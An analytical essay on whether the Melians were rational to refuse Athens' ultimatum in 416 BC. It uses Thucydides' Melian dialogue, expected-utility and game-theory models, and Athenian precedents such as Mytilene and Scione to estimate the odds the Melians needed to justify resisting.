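# Were the Melians rational to refuse submission to Athens?

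## What did Athens demand, and what could the Melians choose?

In the summer of 416 BC Athens, the strongest naval power in Greece, landed an army on the small Aegean island of Melos and told its leaders to submit and pay tribute or face destruction. They refused. The Athenians besieged the city, took it the following winter, killed the men they had captured and sold the women and children into slavery. The Athenian historian Thucydides set down the talks that preceded the siege in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919, in Charles Foster Smith's translation), in a passage known as the Melian dialogue. It is famous mostly for what the Athenians say about power. Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, complained that modern readers look at the episode almost entirely from the Athenian side, although the Melians faced an equally compelling problem, whether a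 small state should submit to or resist an enemy it could not hope to match.

### Melos between Athens and Sparta

Melos lies about 110 kilometres off the Greek mainland and covers 59 square miles. Bosworth's encyclopedia article *Athens and Melos* puts its ancient population at not much more than three thousand. Its people traced their descent to colonists from Sparta, the leading land power in Greece and the head of an alliance of cities in the Peloponnese, the country's southern peninsula. Athens led a rival alliance, which had begun as a league against Persia and had become an empire. Most of its members were by then subject allies, which kept their land but paid tribute and followed Athens in war. When the two alliances went to war in 431 BC, Melos and neighbouring Thera were the only islands in the Cyclades group outside the Athenian alliance.

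Athens had already tried to bring Melos into its alliance. In 426 BC the general Nicias came with sixty ships and two thousand hoplites (heavily armed infantry) because, Thucydides explains, the islanders would not join. Nicias ravaged the countryside and left. A year later Athens put Melos on its list of tribute-payers, but the Melians paid nothing. Thucydides writes that they had been neutral until the Athenians plundered their land and were openly hostile afterwards, but he doesn't say what they did. An inscription records a Melian gift to Sparta's war fund, but Bosworth thinks it probably dates from much later. So by 416 the Melians had already seen one large Athenian force leave without subduing them, and had ignored a demand for tribute without being punished.

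By then the war had officially stopped. The Peace of Nicias, which Athens and Sparta swore in 421 BC, was meant to last fifty years but began to fail almost at once. Livius' *Thucydides on the Peace of Nicias* recounts that Sparta could not hand back Amphipolis as promised, Athens held on to Pylos in the Peloponnese, and several of Sparta's allies rejected the treaty. In 418 BC Athenian troops fought beside Sparta's enemies at Mantinea and lost. Thucydides refuses to call these years peace. For six years and ten months neither power invaded the other's home territory, but they did each other as much harm as they could elsewhere. The timing was awkward for Melos, because the truce freed Athenian ships and soldiers for other work, and any Spartan who wanted to help the island had to consider the treaty.

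### The force and the offer

The fleet that arrived in 416 had thirty Athenian ships, six from Chios and two from Lesbos. It carried three hundred archers, twenty mounted archers and about fifteen hundred hoplites from the allies and the islands. It also carried Athenian hoplites, twelve hundred in Smith's translation and sixteen hundred in Richard Crawley's older one. Either way, the army had at least three thousand men, roughly as many as the island had inhabitants.

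The generals, Cleomedes and Tisias, made camp and sent envoys before doing any damage. Near the end of the talks, the envoys offered "alliance on a tribute-paying basis and liberty to enjoy your own property" (Thucydides, *The Melian Dialogue*, translated by Rex Warner). Melos would become a subject ally but, according to Bosworth, would keep its political institutions. If the Melians refused, the envoys promised war. They spoke of ruin and the city's destruction but did not say what would happen to its people.

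Athens gave the Melians an ultimatum, despite the long dialogue that surrounded it. Dal Borgo (2019), in *The Melian Dilemma*, analyses the episode with game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, and models it as a very short game. Athens makes a single offer, Melos accepts or rejects it, and Athens carries out the consequence. The Melians tried several times to negotiate, without success. Bosworth argues that this was because the Athenian assembly had already voted for the expedition and given the generals their orders, so they could not have sailed home with a treaty of friendship even if the Melians had won the argument. That may overstate how little freedom the generals had. James (2024), in *Indicting the Athenians in the Melian dialogue*, cites scholars who allow Athenian generals more discretion, and points out that the envoys never claim to lack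 authority. They defend the policy as their own, which gave the Melians even less reason to expect a better offer.

### The talks

Thucydides composed the speeches in his history himself. He says that he made speakers say what the occasion called for, while keeping to the general sense of their actual words (passage presented in three translations in Lehmann, 2015, *Thucydides 1.22*). This section therefore examines the choice he presents, which may differ from the one the Melian leaders faced.

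The Melian leaders heard the envoys away from the popular assembly. The envoys proposed to argue point by point, provided that everyone kept to the safety of the city. They ruled out appeals to justice, which they said counts only where neither side can overpower the other; everywhere else, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." To this the Melians replied that fair dealing protects everyone, including Athens if its empire should ever fall, but the envoys were content to take that risk. The Melians asked to stay neutral and friendly, and the envoys refused because the subject cities would read such a friendship as Athenian weakness. When the Melians warned that an attack would turn the remaining neutrals into enemies, the envoys replied that mainland states worried Athens much less than free islanders and resentful subjects did. The Melians then argued that if those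 subjects risked so much to escape the empire, a people still free would be cowards not to try everything before submitting. The envoys answered that the question was survival, not honour. When the Melians appealed to the luck of war, the envoys warned them that hope (*elpis*) was a luxury for people with something in reserve. They also dismissed the Melians' trust in the gods and in Sparta, told them not to let the word "disgrace" lead them to ruin, repeated the terms and withdrew.

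Left alone, the Melians returned to their original position. They would not give up in a moment the freedom of a city seven hundred years old. They would trust in the gods and the Spartans, and they again invited Athens to make a treaty and leave them neutral. As they left, the Athenian envoys said that only the Melians treated the future as more certain than what was in front of them.

### The siege

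The Athenians built a wall around the city, dividing the work among the allied contingents, and most of the army then went home. The rest blockaded Melos by land and sea. One night the Melians attacked the stretch of wall facing their market, killed some of the guards and carried grain and other supplies into the city. In the winter they took another stretch that was thinly guarded. Athens sent reinforcements under Philocrates, the siege tightened, and some people inside the city turned traitor. Thucydides reports that the Melians then surrendered and left their fate to the Athenians. The Athenians killed all the adult men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and later sent five hundred colonists to live on the island.

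Dal Borgo takes the two sorties as a sign that Athens had far more trouble winning than its envoys had predicted. This seems right about the fighting, but neither attack broke the blockade, and hunger probably did more than assault to end the siege. Within two years the comic poet Aristophanes was joking on the Athenian stage about "Melian starvation." According to *Athens and Melos*, enough Melians escaped to form a viable community on the island again after Athens lost the war in 404 BC, though no one could have counted on that in 416.

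### Four courses of action

Submission was the only choice whose outcome the Melians could know from Athens' offer, assuming Athens kept its word. Melos could not defeat an army of that size in the field, so to succeed by fighting, the Melians would have had to hold their walls until the besiegers gave up or help arrived.

The Melians wanted neutrality and proposed it both during the talks and in their final answer. But neutrality needed Athenian consent, and once the envoys refused, the Melians could only submit or fight. There was a precedent for a compromise. Under the Peace of Nicias, six northern cities that Sparta was giving up were to pay tribute to Athens, remain independent and belong to neither alliance. Nobody in Thucydides' account suggests exchanging tribute for neutrality at Melos. The envoys might well have rejected that too, since their main objection was to how a free island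 would look to Athens' subjects.

There was also the possibility of refusing now and surrendering later. The envoys insisted that everything hung on one deliberation, which makes this course easy to overlook, but a city under siege can open its gates on any day. What that was worth depended on how Athens would treat people who had made it pay for a siege. Bosworth describes a general Greek principle of sparing those who surrendered unconditionally, which had an obvious logic, since otherwise nobody would gain by surrendering. Athens' own record was mixed:

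- At Potidaea, early in the war, Athenian generals let the defeated inhabitants leave, and Athens censured the generals for settling without asking the assembly.
- At Mytilene, in 427 BC, the assembly voted to kill all the men of military age, changed its mind the next day, and still executed more than a thousand as instigators.
- At Scione, in 421 BC, the Athenians did to the population what they would later do to the Melians.

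Unlike Mytilene and Scione, which were allies in revolt, Melos had never been an ally of Athens, so its leaders had some grounds to expect gentler treatment, though no promise of it. A late surrender would likely bring harsher terms than immediate submission, and nobody could say how much harsher. Melos ended up surrendering late, and Thucydides mentions no attempt to reopen talks before the city was lost.

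### What "rational" can mean

Arguments about whether the Melians were rational tend to run three different questions together.

One question is whether the Melians' beliefs about the siege, the Spartans and Athenian intentions were reasonable, given the evidence they had. This is separate from whether those beliefs turned out to be true. The envoys criticized the Melians' reasoning in their parting remark, accusing them of believing things because they wanted them to be true.

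Another question is whether refusal was the best choice given those beliefs and what the Melians wanted. Philosophers call this instrumental rationality, and the standard test for it is expected utility. For each choice, one multiplies the value the chooser places on each possible outcome by its probability, then adds up the results. The choice with the highest total is the rational one. Dal Borgo offers simple numbers for Melos: 1 for continued independence, −1 for destruction, and for life as a subject ally some fraction *x* of the value of independence. If *x* is 0.2 and the Melians think they have a one-in-ten chance of keeping their independence by fighting, refusal is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, far less than the 0.2 for submission. If they think they have seven chances in ten, refusal is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and is the better choice. These figures are illustrative, and the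 scheme is crude because it leaves out the suffering of the siege and intermediate outcomes such as a late surrender on tolerable terms. It still shows that judging the refusal requires knowing how bad submission was for the Melians, as well as how bad their odds were.

The remaining question is whether the Melians' ends were reasonable. Expected utility takes values as given, so it can't be used to criticise a person who ranks subjection barely above death. But the Athenians did challenge the Melians' values. As James observes, the envoys argued both that safety should be the Melians' highest goal and that submission was the way to reach it. The Melians agreed at the outset to discuss safety, then went on arguing like people who also cared about freedom and about not being cowards. Bosworth reads the dialogue as pushing them towards whatever decision would minimise suffering, so his verdict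 that they should have yielded depends partly on a view about what leaders ought to value when other people's lives are at stake.

The three questions can have different answers. Someone convinced on flimsy grounds that a Spartan fleet was coming might still choose well given that conviction. All three questions are also separate from the guilt of Athens. James borrows a case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which a kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, that he will return this child only for a ransom, and that the parents should therefore pay. The argument is vile when the kidnapper makes it, because he made its second premise true, yet the parents may sensibly reach the same conclusion when they talk it over themselves. James uses the case to explain why the envoys' advice repels so many readers, but the case doesn't settle whether the advice was sound.

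The massacre does not settle the matter either, because a decision can only draw on what the person deciding could have known at the time. A patient who dies in an operation that succeeds ninety-five times in a hundred was not foolish to accept it. The Athenians themselves had once refused to submit to a much larger power. In 480 BC they abandoned their city to the Persian army, fought at sea off Salamis and won. They boasted about it for generations, but their decision to fight would have been just as wise or as reckless if they had lost.

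No rescuer reached Melos during the months of the siege, which suggests that rescue was never very likely. But this counts against the Melians only to the extent that they could have seen in the summer of 416 that rescue was unlikely. The envoys predicted that Sparta, luck and hope would all deceive the Melians, but Thucydides almost certainly knew how the siege had ended when he wrote that line, so its accuracy is little evidence of what anyone on the island could have foreseen.

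## How good did the odds have to be for refusal to pay?

The more tolerable submission was compared with defeat, the better the Melians' chance of keeping their freedom had to be to justify refusing. Their long odds alone therefore don't settle whether refusal was rational. Dal Borgo's game is a convenient starting point for working out what odds they needed, although it needs some corrections first.

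### Dal Borgo's game

In this game, Dal Borgo values independence for the Melians at 1, submission at *x* and destruction at −1. If Melos submits, Athens gets the remaining 1 − *x*, which represents the assets and authority that pass to it from Melos. If Melos refuses and Athens destroys it, Athens gets 0, because its empire is no larger than before. Dal Borgo leaves out the costs of war because, she says, they barely figure in the talks.

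On these payoffs, submission is better for Melos whenever *x* is above −1, so even a Melian who dreads subjection should accept it. The actual Melians refused, which Dal Borgo attributes to their treating an uncertain future as more certain than it was. But no branch of her tree ends in independence, the outcome worth 1, so refusal can only make sense for someone who thinks subjection is worse than destruction.

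Her illustration of *x* also seems to be reversed. She suggests 20% for someone who cares little about freedom and 60% for someone who cares a great deal. But *x* is what life is worth to the Melians once they have lost their freedom, so people who value freedom a lot should have the lower figure. The reversal doesn't matter in a game where Melos cannot win, but once the odds of winning are included, it would imply that people who value freedom more need better odds before they fight. In what follows, 0.2 represents Melians who value freedom a lot and 0.6 represents those who value it less.

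Athens's payoffs also raise a difficulty. If destroying Melos leaves Athens exactly where it was, then so does sailing home, which doesn't require a siege. Athens would therefore have no reason to carry out its threat. Dal Borgo avoids the problem by assuming that the generals had no authority to do anything else. Serafim (2026), in *Project Fear*, keeps the payoffs from her earlier doctoral thesis but gives Athens a motive. A siege of Melos would use up Athenian resources, but it might deter later revolts by Athens's subject allies. The Melians' decision depends on their own payoffs and the chance of each outcome, so this motive matters to it only because it makes an attack more likely.

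### Adding a chance of success

Let *p* be the chance, in the Melians' estimation, that they refuse and stay independent. It covers every way this might happen, whether Athens thinks better of the siege, the walls hold or the Spartans come. For now, suppose that failure means destruction. The expected utility of refusing is then

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

Refusing is better than submitting when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *x*, which is the same as

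*p* > (1 + *x*)/2.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which is 60% for Melians with *x* = 0.2 and 80% for Melians with *x* = 0.6.

The break-even probability is the position of submission on the scale from the worst outcome to the best. Submission is worth only a fifth as much as independence here, but the scale runs from −1 to 1, so its value of 0.2 is 60% of the way up. The choice of −1 and 1 is a matter of convenience. If destruction were 0, submission 60 and independence 100, the break-even probability would still be 60%.

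Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, used the same reasoning to study blackmail. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture he gave in 1959, gives the victim two choices, to resist or comply, and the threatener two, to let it pass or punish. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* works through his example of a woman who passed a New York bank teller a note threatening to throw acid in his face unless he filled a bag with money. Suppose the damage to the teller is 0 if he resists and she does nothing, 20 if he hands over the money and 100 if he resists and she carries out the threat. His expected damage from resisting is then 100 times the chance that she carries it out, so he should hand over the money if that chance exceeds one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. On Dal Borgo's scale, handing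 over the money is worth 0.6, and the teller needs a better than 80% chance of getting away with resistance, the same as the Melian with *x* = 0.6.

Unlike the teller, the Melians might survive even if the threat was carried out. Suppose their leaders thought there was a one in ten chance that Athens would leave without a siege and, if it stayed, a one in ten chance that Melos would outlast the siege. Then *p* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, which is less than a third of what a Melian with *x* = 0.2 would need.

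### If subjection is as bad as death

When *x* is −1, the break-even probability falls to zero and any chance, however small, is worth taking. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow has argued that the Melians were in roughly this position. *Rationality, Realism, and the Melian Dialogue* (Hervey 2018) reports his argument that political independence was for the Melians "what makes life worth living", so they were indifferent between dying and living under Athens.

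Hervey rejects this on two grounds. The first is that the Melians agreed to discuss their safety, using a word (*soteria*) that he takes to mean staying alive, and they would have had no reason to discuss it if they saw no value in survival. This is rather weak evidence, because the Athenians had set the agenda and the Melians may have accepted it to keep the talks going. His second ground is better, that people who submit and stay alive may become free again. Thebes, for example, had gone over to the Persians during their invasion of Greece and recovered its independence when they lost.

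To include this second objection in the formula, suppose that subjection is as bad as death while it lasts, but that the Melians have a chance *r* of escaping it later. If we ignore the years of waiting, submission is now worth 2*r* − 1, and refusal is still worth 2*p* − 1. Refusal is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than *r*. Even Melians who hated subjection as much as Lebow supposes would have had to think that they were likelier to keep their freedom by fighting in 416 than to regain it by waiting. They might have thought so, but it doesn't follow from their love of freedom.

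The same arithmetic applies to hopes of a Spartan rescue. Neville Morley's interactive version of the dialogue, which prompted Dal Borgo's analysis, allows a small chance of rescue, but only after someone has played the Melian side several times. Morley wants players to ask whether it is rational to risk a whole city on that chance. If rescue were the only hope and had a 5% chance, refusal would be the better choice only for people who valued subjection at less than −0.9, barely above destruction.

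### If defeat is milder than destruction

All these figures assume that a failed resistance ends in annihilation. It did, but the Melians were choosing before they knew that, and a city that lost a siege might also surrender on terms. Call the value of failure *d*. Refusing is now worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*, and it is better than submitting when

*p* > (*x* − *d*)/(1 − *d*).

Setting *d* at −1 gives the earlier formula, under which a Melian with *x* = 0.2 needed a chance of 60%. If *d* is −0.2 instead, he needs a chance of only 0.4/1.2, or 33%.

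Valuing failed resistance at −0.2 requires only modest optimism about Athenian mercy. It corresponds to a four-in-five chance of harsh but bearable terms, worth 0, and a one-in-five chance of a massacre. The table gives the break-even probability for a few combinations.

| Value of submission (*x*) | Defeat worth −1 | Defeat worth −0.6 | Defeat worth −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 75% | 67% |
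| 0.2 | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| −0.2 | 40% | 25% | any chance above 0 |

The more people mind subjection, the more a milder defeat lowers the chance of success they need to justify refusing. The drop is only 13 percentage points in the top row but 40 in the bottom row, where losing a siege is no worse than giving in. Melians who thought a late surrender would bring much the same terms as an early one could resist at little risk, whatever their chance of success.

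The envoys' warning about hope is more about *d* than *p*. In the translation quoted in Ancient Pasts' *Thucydides’ Hope*, they allow that people with abundant resources may indulge in hope "if not without loss, at all events without ruin." If failure would be only a setback worth 0 to a rich city, then with *x* at 0.2 it can reasonably gamble on any chance above 20%. A city that failure would wipe out needs a chance above 60%. So the Athenians could have accepted the Melians' estimate of their chances and still had a case for submission, provided they were right about what defeat would mean.

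Dal Borgo's model also leaves out factors that weaken the case for refusal. One is the cost of war, and Hervey points out that fighting would have been expensive for Melos even if it won. If independence after a siege is worth 0.8 instead of 1, the Melian with *x* = 0.2 who expects destruction on defeat needs odds of 67% instead of 60%. One success also wouldn't have guaranteed Melos's future independence. Nicias sailed away from the island in 426, but another Athenian fleet came ten years later.

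### Rankings and numbers

No text shows that submission was worth 0.2 to anyone on Melos, so Hervey declines to use such figures. His payoffs are ordinal, which means they rank the outcomes without measuring how far apart they are. Dal Borgo's *x* is cardinal, so it also measures those distances, which a break-even probability requires. Two Melians might both rank independence first, submission second and destruction last, but if one valued submission at 0.6 and the other at −0.8, the first would need odds of 80% to refuse and the second only 10%.

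Ober's *The Greeks and the Rational* describes a standard way to measure such distances, which is to offer a person lotteries and find the point at which they no longer care which they get. For Melos, that would mean asking a leader to choose between certain submission and a gamble on independence or destruction, then changing the odds until he could not decide. If that happened at a 60% chance of independence, his *x* would be 0.2. Because the 0.2 is calculated from the 60%, a Melian couldn't use the formula to find what odds to demand, but he could use it to check whether his demands are consistent and how they should change if defeat turns out to be milder, or victory to bring heavier losses, than he supposed.

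Ober notes that Greek writers did not attach numbers to probabilities, although he argues that they did weigh likelihood against advantage. We have only the Melians' one decision to go on, and it fits too many combinations of odds and values. They may have thought their chances excellent and subjection merely bad, or their chances poor and subjection almost as bad as death. Hervey favours the explanation that they overestimated their odds, and Lebow that they put a very low value on life under Athens, but the refusal alone is not enough evidence to choose between the two.

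Rankings alone still settle some cases. If the Melians had no chance of success and preferred subjection to defeat, they should have submitted, however much they loved freedom. Dal Borgo's tree includes only this case, so the size of *x* makes no difference there. If they had some chance and thought defeat no worse than submission, they should have refused, however small the chance. If they ranked submission between independence and defeat, refusal was the better choice only if their chance of success was above a break-even point between 0 and 100%, so the answer depends on both how weak Melos was and how much the Melians valued freedom.

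The range narrows a good deal if we think the Melians would sensibly have preferred tribute to a coin toss between independence and destruction. Refusal would then have needed better than even odds of success, assuming defeat meant destruction.

Historical evidence can narrow the range of the remaining values. The value of *p* depends on whether Athens would attack, how long a besieged city could feed itself and whether Sparta would send help. The value of *x* depends on what subject allies paid and gave up, and whether Athens kept to its terms afterwards. The best guide to *d* is what the Melians knew about Athens' treatment of other cities that held out. These values may also have varied within the city. Suppose a member of the ruling group stood to lose his position and valued submission at −0.2, while a farmer outside the group valued it at 0.6. If refusal had an even chance of success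 and failure meant destruction, the member of the ruling group should have fought and the farmer should have submitted.

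## Could the Melians believe the Athenian threat?

The Melians' chance of staying free and the likely consequences of defeat both depended on how seriously they should have taken the envoys. Hervey treats the dialogue as failed compellence, the use of a threat to make another party act rather than to deter it from acting. Compellence needs a credible threat, one that the target has reason to expect the other side will carry out if it refuses. In *Thucydides Roundtable, Book IV*, Metz finds it hard to believe that the Melian leaders accepted the death of their city for the sake of honour, and thinks it more likely that they "did not consider the Athenian threat credible." But the envoys made two threats, to attack Melos and to destroy it after a defeat, and the Melians could have believed one and doubted the other.

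### An army already ashore

The Melians' opening reply suggests that they expected an attack. In Crawley's translation, which Fordham University reproduces, they tell the envoys that Athens' military preparations are "too far advanced" to match its offer of calm discussion. They expect war if they win the argument and slavery if they lose it. So if disbelief explains their refusal, they must have doubted Athens' patience or its cruelty rather than its willingness to start a war.

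The Melians had good grounds to expect an attack. Athens had already paid to ship about three thousand soldiers to the island, and the two generals, Cleomedes and Tisias, had personal reasons to use them. Bosworth points out that they would have remembered the commanders of an earlier expedition to Sicily, whom Athens punished with exile and fines for their supposed failure. Even if Cleomedes and Tisias had the authority to sail home with a treaty of friendship, they would have risked similar punishment.

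If the fleet had left after the Melians refused, the allied and island troops would also have taken the story home to the cities whose obedience worried Athens.

### How one siege could pay for itself

The envoys' argument about reputation gives Athens a motive for a siege that might cost more than Melos was worth. They say they fear their own subjects more than Sparta, because subjects who overthrow their rulers take a worse revenge. According to the envoys, these subjects assume that any city still independent is strong and that Athens leaves it alone out of fear, whether or not the city is in the right. A subject city thinking about revolt will therefore treat a free Melos as evidence that Athens is weak, especially since Melos is a small island and Athens claims to rule the sea.

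Serafim says that Melos was playing a single game for its survival, while for Athens the siege was one round of a repeated game, in which other cities watched each round before deciding how to act.

A simple calculation shows how much deterrence Athens needed. Suppose Athens has *N* subject cities, putting down a revolt costs *R*, the siege costs *C*, and the fall of Melos lowers each city's chance of revolting by *e*. The siege then pays for itself when

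*N* × *e* × *R* > *C*.

If Athens has a hundred subject cities and putting down a revolt costs as much as besieging Melos, the siege is worthwhile as long as it lowers each city's chance of revolt by more than one percentage point. These numbers are invented, and they leave out both the tribute and land Athens would gain and the hostility the Melians warned it would provoke among other neutrals. But they show why a large empire might spend far more on a small island than the island was worth.

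The argument works only if subject cities learn this lesson from Melos. The Melians doubted it, and asked whether Athens' subjects saw no difference between a stranger and a rebel. But the Athenians believed it, and that was enough to predict what they would do. There is some evidence that Greek commanders thought this way. Bosworth notes that the Spartan general Brasidas, trying to win over the northern city of Acanthus, had argued that his campaign would suffer badly if the first city he approached turned him down.

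The ultimatum also made it harder for Athens to withdraw. Before the summer of 416, subject cities could assume that Melos was independent because Athens did not care about it. Once a fleet had landed and demanded submission, they would put any withdrawal without it down to failure or fear. The envoys boasted, as a warning to the Melians, that Athens had never abandoned a siege out of fear, and they would want to protect that record.

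### Why the Melians might have doubted it

The Melians' best reason to doubt the threat was their own experience, since Nicias had left in 426 without their submission, although he had more ships than Athens sent ten years later. But Thucydides describes his fleet sailing straight from Melos to Oropus on the mainland, where the hoplites landed and marched inland to join the full levy from Athens by prior arrangement. Bosworth calls the raid on Melos "rather desultory." The Melians could fairly count it as a success, but they had outlasted a force that was due elsewhere, and Thucydides mentions no other destination for the army of 416.

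Athens had tolerated an independent Melos for most of the war, which Lebow (1984), in *The Paranoia of the Powerful*, finds more puzzling than the attack. If Melian independence was dangerous in 416, it must have been dangerous from the beginning of the war, so it is unclear why Athens waited. A Melian could reasonably have suspected that the argument about reputation was an excuse, and that Athens could tolerate a free Melos as it had before.

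One explanation is that Athens had recently become more anxious about its prestige. Livius connects the attack with the defeat at Mantinea in 418, after which Athenian prestige "needed a boost." Athens suffered another embarrassment the year before the attack, when, according to Thucydides, a northern expedition broke up, chiefly because the Macedonian king Perdiccas deserted the Athenian side. Lebow also sees the invasion as a display of power and resolve, with no strategic need behind it. If this is right, the years of tolerance were a poor guide to how Athens would act in 416, because it now needed a victory and would find it harder to leave without one.

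Another explanation is that Athens had more urgent uses for its ships until the peace, as Nicias' itinerary suggests. If so, the Melians had more reason to hope, since a new war might call the besiegers away. However, Athens had kept up its blockade of the northern city of Scione from 423 to 421, through the last stretch of fighting with Sparta. A blockade also didn't need the whole army. Bosworth estimates that the detachment Athens left at Melos probably still equalled the island's male population.

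The odds of a quick withdrawal were therefore poor, and even a generous estimate of them wouldn't have justified refusal. If a Melian thought there was a one in three chance that the fleet would leave, and a one in ten chance of outlasting a siege if it stayed, his chance of keeping his freedom would be 40%. But someone who valued submission at 0.2 needed a 60% chance if defeat meant destruction. To justify refusing, he would have had to expect outside help or a milder defeat.

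### What Athens did to defeated cities

The envoys were less clear about what defeat would mean. They said that by submitting the Melians would avoid "suffering the worst," and that Athens would gain by not destroying them. Bosworth, disagreeing with the historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix, thinks this plainly meant that Athens would wipe out Melos if it resisted. But a city can be destroyed without a massacre, for instance by driving out its people. The envoys had also just said that an imperial power such as Sparta was not so terrible to those it defeated, and Bosworth thinks they meant to include Athens.

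The Melians could compare these words with what Athens had done elsewhere.

| City | Relation to Athens | How it fell | What happened to its people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carystus, 470s | Outside the Athenian league | Came to terms during a war | Joined the league |
| Potidaea, winter of 430–429 | Ally in revolt | Came to terms after a long siege | Left the city |
| Mytilene, 427 | Ally in revolt | Surrendered after its common people turned against the revolt | More than a thousand executed, the rest spared |
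| Mende, 423 | Ally in revolt | Fell quickly, with its citizens divided | Kept their property and constitution |
| Scione, 421 | Ally in revolt | Held out for about two years | Men killed, women and children enslaved |

Mytilene came within hours of sharing Scione's fate. It was a privileged ally with its own fleet, and the Athenians were angrier still because Peloponnesian ships had crossed the Aegean in a failed attempt to help it. The assembly voted to kill all the men and sent a ship with the order. The next day it reversed the decision by an almost equal show of hands and sent a second ship, whose crew ate at their oars and slept in turns. The second ship arrived just after the Athenian commander had read the first decree.

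Thucydides, in *The Mitylenian Debate, from Peloponnesian War 3, 36-50*, gives two speeches from the second day about what a defeated city should expect. The politician Cleon, who wanted the massacre of the Mitylenians to go ahead, argued that if success brought freedom and failure brought "nothing so very terrible," allies would revolt on the slightest pretext. His opponent Diodotus replied that a harsher penalty wouldn't prevent revolts, because cities revolt only when they expect to win. He thought it would instead change what they did once they saw that they were losing. At present, a losing city came to terms while it could still repay Athens' expenses and go on paying tribute. If it would be punished in the same way whether it surrendered "late or soon," it would hold out to the end, and Athens would have to pay for a long siege and would be left with a ruined city.

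Diodotus won, but the settlement was still harsh. Mytilene lost its walls and ships, and Athens divided most of the land on Lesbos into three thousand lots. It reserved three hundred for the gods and gave the rest to Athenians, who charged the islanders rent to farm land they had once owned.

Athens did not reverse its sentence on Scione. The city had revolted in 423 with encouragement from Brasidas, and before the siege began the assembly passed Cleon's motion to put its people to death. Neighbouring Mende also revolted, but Athenian generals prevented a massacre there, which Bosworth thinks must have given the people of Scione some hope. Thucydides reports that after Scione fell, Athens gave its land to the Plataeans, allies who had lost their own city. This weakened Diodotus' point about ruins, because Athens could use an empty city to settle its allies.

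Cleon's speech gave the Melians, who were not rebels, some reason to expect better treatment than Scione received. He said he could make allowances for people who revolted because they couldn't bear Athenian rule. His main charge against Mytilene was that it had attacked a city that treated it well, which he could not have said about Melos.

But the envoys gave innocence little weight in their own reasoning. If Athens was attacking Melos to frighten its subjects, a massacre would frighten them more than a lenient settlement. Melos was also so small that killing its population would cost Athens little in tribute, and Athens had imposed its harshest punishment in the most recent precedent.

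Counting the five cities equally gives a one in five chance of a massacre, but this is too crude because Mytilene escaped so narrowly and Scione's fate was so recent. Near-certainty would also have been hard to justify. A careful Melian might have put the chance between a fifth and a half. Someone who valued submission at 0.2 and any lesser penalty at 0 would then need a 33% to 47% chance of success to justify resisting. Valuing lesser penalties at 0 may understate how harshly Athens treated Mytilene, and a lower value would raise those figures.

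### The price of surrendering later

How Athens would treat Melos depended largely on how late it surrendered. In the first weeks of a siege, Melos could still offer to save Athens months of expense by giving in. Carystus, on Euboea, is the closest precedent because it too was outside the Athenian league. Athens had to fight a war to bring it in, and Bosworth notes that it capitulated before it was too late. Melos might have hoped to get the original terms if it also paid for the expedition and perhaps gave up its walls.

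Athens had reason to demand more from cities that delayed. If a city could refuse, wait for the siege wall to go up and then accept the original offer, every city would do so, and Athens would have to send an army each time. By Diodotus' argument, Athens also had reason to stop short of killing those who waited. Someone who accepted both points would expect the terms to get steadily worse during a siege, rather than jump to annihilation on the first day.

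Refusing at first was less reckless than the envoys implied, because the Melians could have tested whether Athens really meant to besiege them and settled once the answer was clear. But each successful sortie would have made it more tempting to hold out a little longer. The leaders who had rejected the ultimatum had a further reason to delay. Athens had singled out the instigators at Mytilene, so these leaders could expect to be executed even if Athens spared everyone else.

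By the winter it was too late to bargain, because the Melians had, according to Thucydides, surrendered unconditionally, which left the decision to the assembly, as at Mytilene. *Athens and Melos* notes that some Melians had made overtures to the besiegers before the surrender. Divisions among the citizens had helped Athens take both Mytilene and Mende, and most of the people there had lived. Melians who hoped that their own divisions would save them had reason to, but the Athenians killed every man they captured.

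## How likely was rescue?

Since Athens was unlikely to give up, the Melians needed something to turn the siege in their favour. In *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*, Thucydides has them give three reasons for hope: luck sometimes evens out a war between unequal sides, the gods would favour those in the right, and Sparta would help its own colonists. They told the Athenian envoys that their confidence was "not so entirely irrational as you think."

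### The fortunes of war

The Melians argued that surrender would end all hope at once, while fighting would keep some of it alive. The Athenian envoys didn't deny that weak cities are sometimes lucky, but they replied that people who stake everything on hope recognize the danger only once they are ruined. Bosworth points out that this was a common theme in Greek literature, and that poets from Hesiod onwards warned the poor and the weak against hope. He also cites a speech in favour of hope, in which the Athenian general Demosthenes urged his men before a battle to hope and not to calculate. But Demosthenes then listed their practical advantages.

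Melos held out for more than six months, and its two sorties went well enough that Athens had to send reinforcements, so the Melians had some reason to count on luck. But Athens could replace the men it lost and Melos could not, so one successful sortie would not be enough. Melos needed a long run of luck or an Athenian disaster elsewhere.

Athens had also shown how much it would pay to finish a siege. At Potidaea it kept three thousand hoplites in place until the city gave in, and paid each of them two drachmas a day, one for himself and one for his servant. The daily total was 6,000 drachmas, or one talent of silver. Athens did suffer a disaster on the necessary scale in 413, when it lost a fleet and an army in Sicily, but Melos would have had to hold out for about three years to benefit from it, and Scione had lasted about two.

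The siege of Plataea by Sparta and its allies shows that luck can save people without saving their city. On a stormy winter night, 212 men climbed over the besiegers' double wall and escaped to Athens. Hunger later forced the rest to surrender, and the Spartans executed more than two hundred of them.

### The favour of the gods

The envoys also answered the Melians' trust in the gods. They said that, as far as anyone could tell, gods and men alike rule wherever they have the power to, so Athens was doing nothing that the gods would punish. They added that Athens had not invented this law and that the Melians would do the same if they were as strong.

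Serafim argues that dismissing the Melians' piety as mere wishful thinking applies modern standards to people who did not set religion against reason, and who routinely brought the gods into political and military decisions. Sparta's behaviour supports him. Thucydides reports that a Spartan army marched to the frontier in 419 but went home because the sacrifices for crossing it were unfavourable, and that the same thing happened again that summer. If the best army in Greece relied on omens in deciding whether to fight, it was not unusual for a Melian to think that the gods took part in wars.

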